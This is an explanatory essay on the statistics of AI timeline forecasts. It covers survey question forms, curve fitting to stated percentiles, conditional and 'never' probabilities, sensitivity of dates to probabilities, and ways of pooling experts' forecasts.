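Some respondents may also have misread the fixed-year questions. About 200 people in the 2023 survey gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which cumulative probabilities cannot do. A few dozen of those gave answers that added up to 100%, as if each number covered only its own stretch of years. The team removed these answers but could not detect the same mistake when the numbers rose. Anyone who read "within 20 years" as "between 10 and 20 years from now" would give too low a probability. Again, this can't be the main cause for retail salespeople, where the medians for 2043 and 2073 alone add up to 140%.

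### Which form is more accurate

Nobody knows whether it is better to ask for a year or for a probability. The 2024 preprint says so, and the team therefore gave the two forms equal weight. Psychological research slightly favours fixed-year questions, but that evidence is mainly about the width of a forecast, while the unexplained difference between the two forms in the AI survey is mostly in the middle of the forecast.

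Grace and colleagues count the effect as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts in general. They also note that the average of many noisy guesses can be quite accurate. Averaging can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but it does not remove a shift that the question causes in everyone's answers, however many people take part.

The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, which could in principle show which form did better, but it is too early for a fair check. The shortest fixed-year question looked ten years ahead, to October 2033. Until then, tasks that have been achieved count in favour of early forecasts, while tasks that haven't can't yet count fully against them. A comparison now would tend to favour the fixed-probability form, because it gives earlier dates. Even a fair result might not apply to milestones that people expect to be decades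 away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on AGI itself.

### Asking both ways

Neither form is known to be better, so it makes sense to use both with the same person. Suppose the forecaster in the running example gives a 10% year of 2030, a 50% year of 2039 and a 90% year of 2070. The interviewer then asks for the chance of arrival before 2032 and before 2050. It's better to ask about years the forecaster hasn't just named, because anyone who said "50% by 2039" a minute ago will repeat it. If the forecaster now gives a 10% chance of arrival before 2032, the answers leave no probability for the time between spring 2030 and the end of 2031, which the forecaster almost certainly doesn't believe.

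The next step is to draw the curve implied by the answers and show it to the forecaster. Adamczewski notes that respondents to the AI survey typed numbers into text fields and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers. Here, the curve through the three percentiles would give about 19% before 2032. The forecaster can raise the 10% to 19%, move the 10% year later, or settle somewhere in between. They should also see how much probability the curve leaves for "never", and say whether they meant it.

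Revision makes the answers consistent, but nobody has shown that it makes forecasts of AI more accurate. People may just adjust their other answers to fit their first ones. Survey organisers should therefore ask half of the respondents for years first and half for probabilities first, and keep both the original and the revised answers. They can then measure how much the form of the question affects the answers, and whether revision reduces that effect.

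Finally, the published result should include the exact question, the form and the order, with separate medians for each form. Short summaries easily lose this. After giving the chance of AGI before 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates on the assumption that it would happen, and the experts' median was 2050. The heading above that result speaks of "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", without the condition. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with an overall chance of 50% lies somewhere between. (This is only approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

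The same panel's launch led to a dispute of this kind. According to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader who checked the full report thought it quite likely that this result was significantly misreported. Printing the question next to the number would have let other readers check the summary too.

Many published forecasts used only one form of the question, and it is too late to ask the other. Someone planning around a fixed-probability date for a distant AI milestone could at least check whether the plan still works if the wait is twice as long, since the other form roughly doubled the wait for machines doing every task.

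## Filling in the whole curve from a few answers

Most published forecasts give two or three points on the curve, and the reader often needs a different one. Someone planning a pension may want the probability of the milestone arriving before 2050 when the forecaster has given only a median and a 25th percentile. The usual method is to assume a shape for the curve, make it pass through the known points and read off the rest. This is quick in a spreadsheet, but the result depends on the assumed shape as well as on the forecaster's beliefs.

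In February 2026, for example, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people who were about to attend. The summit is a small meeting for leading people in work on risks to humanity's survival. The organisers asked for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing and, optionally, the year for 25%. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers were using it. The median answers were 2033 for 50%, from 59 people, and 2030 for 25%, from 48. These dates are probably earlier than a broader group would give, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 is less likely to choose a career working on its risks.

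To get the chance of AGI before 2050, treat the two answers as 4 and 7 years away, and 2050 as 24 years away. For a lognormal curve, the 25th percentile lies 0.674 standard deviations below the median on a logarithmic scale, so

σ = ln(7/4) / 0.674 = 0.83,

F(24) = Φ(ln(24/7) / 0.83) = Φ(1.485) = 93%.

The same method works for any two points. If the forecaster gives probability p₁ that the wait is at most t₁ and probability p₂ that it is at most t₂, then σ = ln(t₂/t₁) / (z₂ − z₁), and the median wait is t₁ × exp(−z₁σ). Here z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard bell curve with probabilities p₁ and p₂ to their left.

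Other curves pass through the same two points. In a log-logistic curve, the odds of arrival grow as a fixed power of the wait. The power here is ln 3 / ln(7/4) = 1.96, so doubling the wait multiplies the odds by just under four. A constant yearly risk from 2030 on would have to be 12.6% to raise the probability from 25% to 50% in three years. A normal distribution over the arrival year would be centred on 2033, with a standard deviation of 4.4 years.

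| Shape | Before 2040 | Before 2050 | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Chance of arrival during 2050 if it hasn't happened yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 80% | 93% | 2046 | 2074 | 9% |
| Log-logistic | 80% | 92% | 2047 | 2099 | 7% |
| Constant yearly risk from 2030 | 81% | 95% | 2045 | 2062 | 13% |
| Normal | 94% | over 99.9% | 2039 | 2043 | 61% |

We can rule out the normal curve because it puts about 6% of the probability before the date of the survey and only about one chance in 15,000 on 2050 or later. People assume a normal curve without noticing when they describe a forecast like this one as "2033, give or take four years".

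The three skewed shapes give probabilities within about one percentage point of each other for 2040 and about three points for 2050, but their 99th percentiles range from 2062 to 2099. So "a bit over 90% before 2050" is a fair reading of the two answers, if AGI is certain to arrive eventually. A 99% date would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape, because the two answers fix only the middle of the curve.

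The last column of the table helps in choosing between shapes. Suppose it is January 2050 and AGI still doesn't exist. Someone who believes the normal curve would then expect it within the year, even after being wrong for decades. Most people would conclude from such a long wait that something was harder than they had thought, and would lower their estimate of the yearly risk. The yearly risk also falls late on in the lognormal and log-logistic curves, whereas with a constant risk it stays the same however long the wait. I'd therefore favour the lognormal or log-logistic for AI forecasts, though this doesn't help much in choosing between those two.

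Small changes in the stated points can matter more than the choice between skewed shapes. Moving the 25% answer from 2030 to 2029 would make the lognormal curve give 84% before 2050, while moving it to 2031 would give 99%. Respondents answered in whole years, so a one-year error is easy to make. The two medians also come from slightly different groups, because 11 people skipped the 25% question, and the curve that joins them may not match any single respondent's view.

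The method can also estimate dates earlier than the ones given. Halstead's two probabilities for the Automated Coder, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, imply a 50% date around the end of 2028 on either a lognormal or a log-logistic curve. These two curves have similar shapes, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. A normal curve through the same points would put 44% of the probability before August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* came out.

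A forecaster's own late percentile is a good check on the assumed tail. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answers for machines doing every task were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. A lognormal curve through those two points puts the 90% point at 80 years, but the median answer was 50 years. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast instead had a longer late tail than the lognormal. Nobody can say in advance whether the assumed tail will be too long or too short, so an interviewer with time for one more question should ask about a late date.

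### Three answers and a curve with two parameters

A curve with two adjustable numbers can generally match only two points, so a third answer may not fit. AI Impacts had this problem with its expert survey, where each respondent gave three answers per milestone. The analysts needed whole curves to combine the two forms of the question and to compare survey rounds, because "within 20 years" meant a different calendar year in each round. They fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Like the lognormal, the gamma is a right-skewed curve for waiting times, but its late tail is thinner. Fitted to the two answers from the summit survey, it gives a 98% probability of the milestone before 2050.

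Adamczewski checked the individual fits from the 2023 round. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve passed through two of the answers and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of no arrival by then from 10% to 0.02%.

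The cause was the way the analysts measured a bad fit. They used least squares, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated and the fitted probabilities. By that measure, moving someone from 90% to 99.98% is no worse than moving them from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead, which for a stated probability p and a fitted probability q is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

This measure is smallest when q equals p, and it rises steeply as q approaches certainty while p does not. Moving from 90% to 99.98% raises it about 25 times as much as moving from 50% to 60%. Fitting with this measure no longer disregarded the early or late answer, but a gamma curve still could not pass through all three answers.

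To match people's answers exactly, Adamczewski used "flexible" curves, which pass smoothly through any number of points. The mathematics behind them is proprietary and Adamczewski sells the software that makes them, but the fitted curves from the survey are public. Adamczewski argues that analysts should override people's answers only if they have a strong theoretical reason to expect a particular shape, and that nobody had given such a reason for the gamma distribution.

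The pooled forecast barely changed with the log loss, the flexible curves or other standard shapes. Adamczewski suggests that this is because most of the original fits were decent, but admits to not fully understanding it. The median answers about tasks are consistent with that explanation. A gamma curve with a shape parameter of 1.5 and a median of 20 years gives 10% at 5 years and 88% at 50, almost exactly what the typical respondent said.

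So a bad fit matters most when the aim is to learn what one person believes. An analyst who pools hundreds of people's answers can probably use any convenient, reasonable curve, as long as the result is not a claim about the far tail. For a single forecaster, it is safer to draw a smooth line through all the stated points and leave the rest of the curve blank.

### When the milestone may never arrive

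All the curves so far rise to 100%, so they assume that the milestone arrives eventually. We can't tell from two early points whether the forecaster agrees. Suppose the summit respondents put 10% on AGI never arriving. A lognormal curve for the other 90% can still pass through 25% in 2030 and 50% in 2033, but the chance before 2050 drops from 93% to 86%. That drop is larger than the change from switching between any of the skewed shapes in the table. The curve also has no 90th percentile, because it approaches 90% but never reaches it.

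If the forecaster does give a probability of arrival, q, and a curve G(t) that assumes arrival, the overall curve is

F(t) = q × G(t).

The overall probability reaches p at the date when the conditional curve reaches p/q. With q at 80%, the overall median is the conditional 62.5th percentile, because 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If p is larger than q, the overall probability never reaches p.

The next table applies this to the running example, with its conditional median of January 2039.

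| Probability of never | Overall 25th percentile | Overall median | Chance before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | February 2033 | January 2039 | 74% |
| 10% | August 2033 | October 2040 | 67% |
| 20% | May 2034 | mid-2043 | 59% |
| 40% | September 2036 | mid-2058 | 45% |
| 50% | January 2039 | none | 37% |

If there is a 40% chance that the milestone never happens, the conditional and overall medians are almost 20 years apart, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will be badly misled. The 25th percentiles differ by only three and a half years.

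The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave its answers in this form, with an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the last three by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those years. The dates for 25% and 50% overall lie between these points, so a straight line between them is accurate enough.

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
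|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| about 2042 | 31% | 25% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is therefore about 2057, seven years later than the 2050 in the institute's heading. The overall 75th percentile is somewhere between 2065 and 2100, but dating it more precisely would mean assuming a shape for the last quarter of the conditional curve. The 90th is after 2100, if it exists. The panel's superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is 40%.

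These conversions treat the panel as one person, but the product of the panel's median answers can differ from the median of each person's own product. For example, three panellists might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, they might give it a 30%, 50% and 60% chance of arriving by 2050, in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own overall probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 28.5%, 40% and 30%, with a median of 30%.

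In this example, the person who is surest of AGI also expects it latest, which is probably unusual. If the people who think AGI more likely also tend to expect it sooner, the error is smaller, and it disappears if the two rankings match perfectly. So 40% is a sensible estimate. The institute could replace it with an exact figure by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

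The panellists were also forecasting when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. The institute's full definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the panellists could easily argue for years about whether a system had met the standard in the last few occupations. Some of the missing 20% may reflect doubt that a majority would ever agree, and some reflects belief in a date after 2100, so it is not purely the probability that AGI never arrives.

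The dispute over the panel's 23% for rapid AI progress came from similar wording. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what share of panellists would choose each one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticised it for then reporting the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, should have answered 23% for rapid. After the objections, the institute revised both its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question is better because its answer is at least the probability of an event, namely a majority agreeing by a certain date.

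### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

A forecast can also depend on what people do before the milestone. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided to assume that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, which settled a confusion among its authors. Their supplementary material had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, such as government intervention, but they had not thought much about these delays and some had left them out. They thought a forecast without slowdowns would be more informative than one that tried to guess how likely each degree of slowdown was.

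This is a reasonable division of labour, since people who study AI progress have no special knowledge of what governments will do. But it leaves a step for the reader. If s is the probability that nobody slows development substantially, the overall curve is

F(t) = s × F_fast(t) + (1 − s) × F_slow(t).

In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AGI before 2028 without a slowdown at 35% to 65%. A reader might use the midpoint, 50%, and put a 70% chance on there being no substantial slowdown by then. If the reader also thinks a slowdown would cut the chance of AGI to 10%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. Without that last estimate, the reader can still put the overall chance between 35% and 50%, provided that a slowdown would not make early arrival more likely.

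Unlike a probability of never, a slowdown may only delay the milestone, so multiplying the whole curve by s would be wrong for later years. By 2060 the slow curve might have nearly caught up with the fast one. The authors also hope the condition will turn out false. The November update argues for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. If the world took that advice, anyone who quotes the update's dates as unconditional predictions would count the authors as wrong.

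### Two points about different events

Two probabilities belong on one curve only if they are about the same milestone, under the same conditions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports two figures from Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and a median of 2040 for full automation. These are different milestones, so the figures should not be read as the 20th and 50th percentiles of one forecast.

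A lognormal curve through Erdil's answers would give only a 60% chance before 2050 and a 90th percentile after 2200. Erdil gave neither figure, and the strange tail comes from combining answers to two different questions, one about an intelligence explosion and one about full automation. An intelligence explosion would be a feedback loop in AI research, in which AI systems find more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed stock of computing power, producing better AI systems and perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Full automation could come without such a loop, through decades of steadier progress, or some time after it, if building robots and factories takes longer than improving software.

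Even the 20% is approximate. In the conversation, Erdil said "maybe" 10% to 20% over the next three years, which runs to late 2029, while Patel's written summary gives about 20% before 2029. Using 10% for the early point would move the fitted 90th percentile more than a century earlier, to about 2108.

The two figures can still constrain each other if the reader states how the events are related. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion would bring full automation within two years can infer that Erdil's probability of full automation by 2031 should be at least 20%. The true point on the curve could be well above this lower limit, because full automation might also arrive without an explosion.

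Smaller differences in definition cause the same problem. The summit survey's definition of AGI covers manual jobs as well as office work, and one respondent said their dates would be one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. If a reader combined a 25% year of 2029 from a forecast about computer jobs with a 50% year of 2033 from one about nearly all jobs, the fitted curve would give an 84% chance before 2050. Two points from the second forecast alone might have given 93%.

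## How far the year moves when the probability moves

In the summit survey, a one-year change in an early answer moved the chance of AGI before 2050 by as much as nine percentage points. A change of a few points in someone's probability can also move a date by decades. How many years the date moves per point depends on where the change falls on the curve.

### Years per percentage point

Write Q(p) for the date by which the probability of arrival reaches p, so that F(Q(p)) = p. If p goes up slightly, the date has to move later until the curve has risen by the same amount. The curve rises by f(Q(p)) per year at that point, so

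dQ/dp = 1 / f(Q(p)).

A percentile moves by the change in probability divided by the yearly probability at that date. If the forecast puts 2% on each year around the median, a change of one percentage point moves the median by half a year. *The Shapes of Things to Come*, a 2016 paper on probability curves, calls the number of years per point the quantile density, and credits the statistician John Tukey with an older name from 1965, the "sparsity index". It is large where the yearly probability is low. Moving the whole curve ten years later doesn't change it, but doubling the wait until each date on the curve doubles it.

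For a lognormal wait, the formula becomes σ × Q / φ(z), where Q is the wait in years, z is the matching point on the standard bell curve and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. The table applies it to the running example.

| Percentile | Date | Yearly probability at that date | One point is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | spring 2030 | 5.3% | 0.2 years |
| 25th | February 2033 | 5.2% | 0.2 years |
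| 50th | January 2039 | 3.3% | 0.3 years |
| 75th | July 2050 | 1.3% | 0.7 years |
| 90th | March 2070 | 0.4% | 2.5 years |

Hardly anyone can tell a 90% belief from an 88% one, and most people round to the nearest five points. If this forecaster rounds that way, "25%" covers dates from August 2032 to August 2033, while "90%" covers late 2064 to mid-2077.

The formula is accurate only for small changes. Going from 90% to 95% takes 19 years, while the formula gives about 12 at 2.5 years per point, because the curve keeps flattening. For changes of more than two or three points late in the curve, it is better to read both dates off the curve and subtract.

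Doubt about whether the milestone will ever arrive makes late dates much more sensitive to small changes in probability. If the forecaster puts 20% on "never", a one-point change moves the overall median by 0.5 years instead of 0.3, and the overall 75th percentile by 5.6 years instead of 0.7. The overall probability also rises more slowly at later dates in the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100. It takes 15 years to rise from 40% to 60%, and another 35 to reach 80%.

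We can also calculate how a change in the date affects the probability. Suppose the forecaster's median wait goes from 12 years to 15 and the log standard deviation stays at 1. The chance of arrival before 2050 is then Φ(ln(23/15)), or 67%, down from 74%. A newspaper could fairly report a three-year delay, but for someone whose plans depend on 2050, the probability has fallen by less than eight percentage points.

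That calculation assumes the forecaster now expects everything to take 25% longer. If they instead expect a fixed three-year delay, the whole curve shifts three years later and the chance before 2050 falls only to 70%. The median is the same in both cases, so anyone who hears only the new median can't tell which change the forecaster made.

### Two medians that fell by 13 and 48 years

The pooled curves from the 2023 survey of AI researchers are much flatter than the one in the running example. Adamczewski recomputed them with the survey team's method.

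| Milestone | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year | Years per point, 20% to 50% | Years per point, 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 2.0 | 24 |

The year 2843 reflects an averaged curve that is almost level for hundreds of years, rather than a prediction about the twenty-ninth century. The curve is so flat because a sizeable minority of respondents gave full automation a low probability even by years when most of the others considered it nearly certain.

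Even the median can shift by years on a curve like this when the probability changes slightly. The published median for occupations is 2116, while Adamczewski's recomputation gives 2110. Near the middle of this curve, that six-year difference probably corresponds to only one or two percentage points of probability.

The same caution applies to the largest change between surveys. The median for occupations fell by 48 years, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 a year later. At 24 years per percentage point, that suggests a change of only two points. This estimate is too low, because 24 is an average from 50% to 80%, and the curve is steeper just past its median than further out.

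Comparing the two surveys at the same date gives a better estimate. A lognormal curve through the 2023 survey's recomputed 50% and 80% years gives a chance of about 57% by 2164, seven points above the 2022 survey's 50%. For 2116, the 2023 survey gave 50%. Grace and colleagues report that the 2022 forecast reached 10% in 2050, and a lognormal curve through that point and the 2022 median gives 37% by 2116, 13 points lower. The 48-year shift in the median therefore corresponds to roughly 7 to 13 points, depending on the date used for the comparison.

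The early part of the curve is more useful for anyone planning within a normal lifetime, and it needs no fitting. The 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2050, and the recomputed 2023 forecast gives 20% by 2051. "The chance by mid-century roughly doubled" describes this change better than "the date moved 48 years closer".

The median for tasks fell by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. By the same calculation, that is a change of 11 or 12 percentage points. The respondents' beliefs therefore shifted by about the same amount in both cases, although one shift is nearly four times as large when measured in years.

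A flat curve magnifies sampling error as well. *Local polynomial estimation of quantile density functions*, a 2026 statistics paper, notes that 1/f appears in the standard formulas for how precisely a sample can fix a percentile. In 2022 only 202 people answered the question about occupations. The average of 202 probabilities has a standard error of at most 3.5 points, which at roughly 4.5 years per point is up to 16 years on the median. The fall of 48 years is well beyond that, and Grace and colleagues found it statistically significant when they tested the respondents who had been asked to give years (p = 0.005). The earlier rise of 26 years, from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, could easily be chance, because the 2016 figure came from at most 97 people.

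### Guessing a median from one probability

Sometimes a forecaster has given only one number. When the AI Futures Project compiled a history of its authors' medians, the oldest figures for Kokotajlo were probabilities rather than dates. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which the group read as "maybe" a median of 2070. By early 2020 he had raised the probability to 40%, which the group read as a median of about 2050.

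So a ten-point rise in the probability, the only figure he wrote down, moves the reconstructed median 20 years earlier. The dates also depend heavily on the width of his curve, which nobody recorded. The table gives the median that each statement implies for lognormal curves of different widths.

| Log standard deviation | 30% by 2040, said in 2018 | 40% by 2040, said in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2046 | 2042 |
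| 1.0 | 2055 | 2045 |
| 1.5 | 2066 | 2049 |
| 2.0 | 2080 | 2053 |

The 30% statement fits medians 34 years apart, and the 40% statement fits medians 11 years apart. The unknown width of the distribution matters less as the stated probability gets closer to 50%. Both of the group's guesses correspond to a log standard deviation of about 1.6, so they are at least consistent with each other.

Lifland's July 2022 forecast allows a rough test of such guesses because it included both a probability of about 20% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Someone who had only the 20%, and assumed the width that fits Kokotajlo's reconstructed medians, would have put Lifland's median in the 2070s, more than twenty years too late. This is one case and a different person, but it suggests that any median rebuilt from a single low probability is uncertain by decades. The group hedged its two readings with "maybe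 something like", but on a graph of medians over time they look like any other points. It is safer to keep the original statement and compare it with later statements about 2040.

### When time passes and nothing happens

A forecast changes even if its author learns nothing except that the milestone hasn't arrived. The probability that lay on the years now past has to go somewhere, and the rule is to scale up what remains. If s years have gone by without the event, the new chance of arrival within t years of the original date is

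(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

In the running example, F(5) is 19%. If the milestone hasn't been reached by January 2032, we rescale the remaining 81% to 100%. The chance of reaching it before 2050 is then (74% − 19%) / 81%, or 68%, and the median moves from January 2039 to April 2042.

| Nothing has happened by | New median | Years still to wait | Chance before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | January 2039 | 12.0 | 74% |
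| January 2032 | April 2042 | 10.3 | 68% |
| January 2037 | early 2048 | 11.1 | 55% |
| January 2042 | spring 2054 | 12.3 | 37% |

The third column shows that from 2027 until the end of 2040, this forecaster would always put the milestone between ten and twelve years away. A consistent forecaster can therefore keep saying that a technology is ten years off, a pattern people often mock, sometimes rightly. By the formula for years per point, each year without the milestone moves the median later by f(s) / 2f(m), where m is the current median. Around the mode, in 2031, the yearly probability is about twice what it is at the median, so the median moves a full year later each year.

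Waiting also makes this forecast wider. The interquartile range grows from 17.5 years to 18.5 by 2032. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty about the Automated Coder. The project replied that it should on average, but that it might become less confident if the milestone came to look further off, because the uncertainty would be "smeared out over more years in the right tail". Someone who began with 20% on "never" should have 24% on it after those five years.

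This gives a baseline for judging whether forecasters have changed their minds. In the 2016 survey, the chance of machines doing every task reached 10% in 2025 and 50% in 2061. By 2022 those dates were 2029 and 2060. It looks as though the researchers had become more doubtful about an early arrival while hardly changing their view of the middle. But put a lognormal curve through the 2016 answers and let six years go by, and the dates become 2028 and 2065 with no change of mind at all. Nearly all of the delay in the 10% date is just the passage of time. The median is the part that contains news, since it came out about five years earlier than waiting alone would have put it. (The two surveys asked different people, so some of that could be chance.)

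The baseline can also show that the passage of time explains very little of a change in the median. One reader of the AI Futures Project took its new model to mean a delay from 2027 to 2031, and wrote that they had lost some trust in the group because of such a drastic slowdown. Part of any such delay comes simply from time passing. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026. If his curve had the shape of the running example, nine uneventful months account for roughly four months of that change, and the rest was a real change of view.

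People watching AI see how fast the systems are improving as well as whether a milestone has arrived, and the pace of improvement can easily outweigh the milestone's absence in a forecast. Between August and November 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved earlier, from about the end of 2028 to some time in 2027, while the scaling rule alone would have moved it slightly later.

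### When to give a year and when to give a probability

The probability of arrival by a fixed year is the better number to report where the cumulative probability curve is flat, and the year that corresponds to a fixed probability is better where the curve is steep. Each is the number that changes least when the forecaster's belief changes a little.

How flat is too flat depends on which errors matter to the reader. Suppose the reader doesn't mind an error of two years or of five percentage points. These errors are equivalent where the curve rises by 2.5 points a year, so the curve counts as flat where it rises more slowly than that. In the running example, it rises faster between the spring of 2028 and the middle of 2042. The forecaster should therefore give years for the percentiles that fall in that period, and probabilities for earlier and later dates.

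The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues are among the steepest. They give a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028 without a slowdown. If their curve rises by about 30 points a year around then, that entire range corresponds to a difference of one year in the date, which is much narrower than the percentages suggest. "Around the end of 2027, or within a year or so after" would give most readers a better idea of the middle of the forecast. A government deciding what must be ready by January 2028 still needs the probability for that date, and should expect it to change a lot with small changes in the evidence.

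Adamczewski recommends never giving the survey's median alone, and suggests saying that automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Those dates come from a different way of pooling the answers, which gives a steeper curve where the date moves about one year per percentage point. Adamczewski adds that rounding them to 2050 and 2100 loses nothing of value, and it changes the probabilities by only two or three points. The same wording would not work for the occupations curve in the table, because the second date would be 2843. For that curve, "about 20% by 2050 and about even odds by 2110" is more informative.

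For the running example, the rule gives a 25% chance by early 2033, 50% by 2039, and 74% before 2050. It leaves out the 90% date of 2070, which the forecaster could move five years earlier or seven years later without noticing a change in their beliefs.

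## Combining the forecasts of many people

In the summit survey of February 2026, the middle half of respondents' median dates for AGI fell between 2031 and 2036. This range describes the spread of their medians, not a 50% chance that AGI will arrive in those years. With the same medians, it would be just as narrow if every respondent's own uncertainty had spanned a century.

In the comments on the survey, one reader thought it understated the uncertainty and cited the AI Futures Project's January 2026 forecasts for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range was 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. Another reader pointed out that each range described one person's uncertainty, while the survey compared many people's medians. The first reader agreed and cited a better comparison, the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The middle half of their 50% dates for full automation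 ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120, a far wider disagreement than at the summit.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and sampling error

Most readers probably wanted a range that combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people, and the summit answers allow a rough estimate of it. The lognormal curve through the typical respondent's two dates had a log standard deviation of 0.83. The quartiles of the medians were 5 and 10 years away, which implies a log standard deviation of about 0.51 between people. If individual uncertainty and disagreement are unrelated, their variances add, so the combined log standard deviation is √(0.83² + 0.51²) = 0.97.

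| What the range describes | Summit survey |
|---|---|
| One typical respondent's uncertainty (middle half) | 2030 to about 2038 |
| Disagreement between medians (middle half) | 2031 to 2036 |
| Both together (middle half) | about 2030 to 2040 |
| Sampling error of the group's median (95%) | about 2032 to 2034 |

The last row shows how much the group's median might have differed if the organisers had surveyed a different 59 people of the same sort. This range shrinks as the sample grows, while the other ranges stay about the same.

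In a large survey, the average forecast has little sampling error even if respondents disagree widely. Older plots of the AI Impacts survey had a 95% bootstrap band around the average curve. An analyst makes such a band by repeatedly drawing respondents at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the average to see how much it varies. Adamczewski worries that casual readers took the band for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot. With about 2,500 answers on tasks and occupations, the average probability for any year has a standard error of at most about one percentage point, but Adamczewski found that the middle half of those answers for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%.

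Labels can mislead in small groups too. In January 2023, eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave dates for an AI that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test. The group's table gives a "95% CI" of 2008 to 2320 for the 90% date, although no member gave a date before 2075. According to a footnote, the interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the members' answers. It therefore describes how much the members disagreed, and it is calculated as if their answers followed a bell curve, which they do not. The interval for the 50% date is 2024 to 2059. The members' average probabilities imply only about a 60% chance of arrival between those years, but a reader could easily take the label to mean 95%.

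In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and reported three measures of spread. The median answer was 18%. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own quartiles were 9% and 28%. When the researchers fitted a curve to each expert's answers and pooled the curves, the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

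To split the pooled spread into its parts, they used the law of total variance:

total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of people's means.

Across all the questions where experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. Reporting only the spread of their medians would therefore leave out about half of the variance. The portion from individual uncertainty varied by question: it was 53% for work hours in 2030 but 41% for the share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in the same year.

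Those questions were about amounts at a set date. A forecast date has no finite variance if the milestone may never arrive, so for dates it is better to assume the milestone will arrive and split the variance of the logarithm of the wait. In the summit survey, disagreement made up a little over a quarter of that variance.

People who agree on when a milestone will arrive may still disagree about its effects, and the spread of their forecast dates does not measure that disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

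### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

There are two obvious ways to average several cumulative curves. An analyst can pick a year and average the probabilities people give it, or pick a probability and average the years by which people's curves reach it. On a graph, the first is a vertical average and the second a horizontal one. For two people,

F(t) = ½F₁(t) + ½F₂(t) or Q(p) = ½Q₁(p) + ½Q₂(p),

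where Q(p) is again the date at which the probability reaches p.

Suppose that in January 2027 two forecasters both have lognormal curves with a log standard deviation of 1, but one has a median wait of 5 years and the other 45. Although their medians differ by a factor of nine, this disagreement accounts for only 55% of the total variance on the logarithmic scale, close to the share that Murphy and colleagues found between experts.

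The year 2050 is 23 years away. The first forecaster gives a probability of Φ(ln(23/5)) = 94% for arrival before then and the second gives Φ(ln(23/45)) = 25%, so the average probability is 59%. Averaging the years instead means averaging the two waits at each probability, which are 5 × exp(z) and 45 × exp(z), where z is the matching point on the bell curve. The result is 25 × exp(z), another lognormal curve with a median of 25 years, and the probability of arrival before 2050 is then Φ(ln(23/25)) = 47%.

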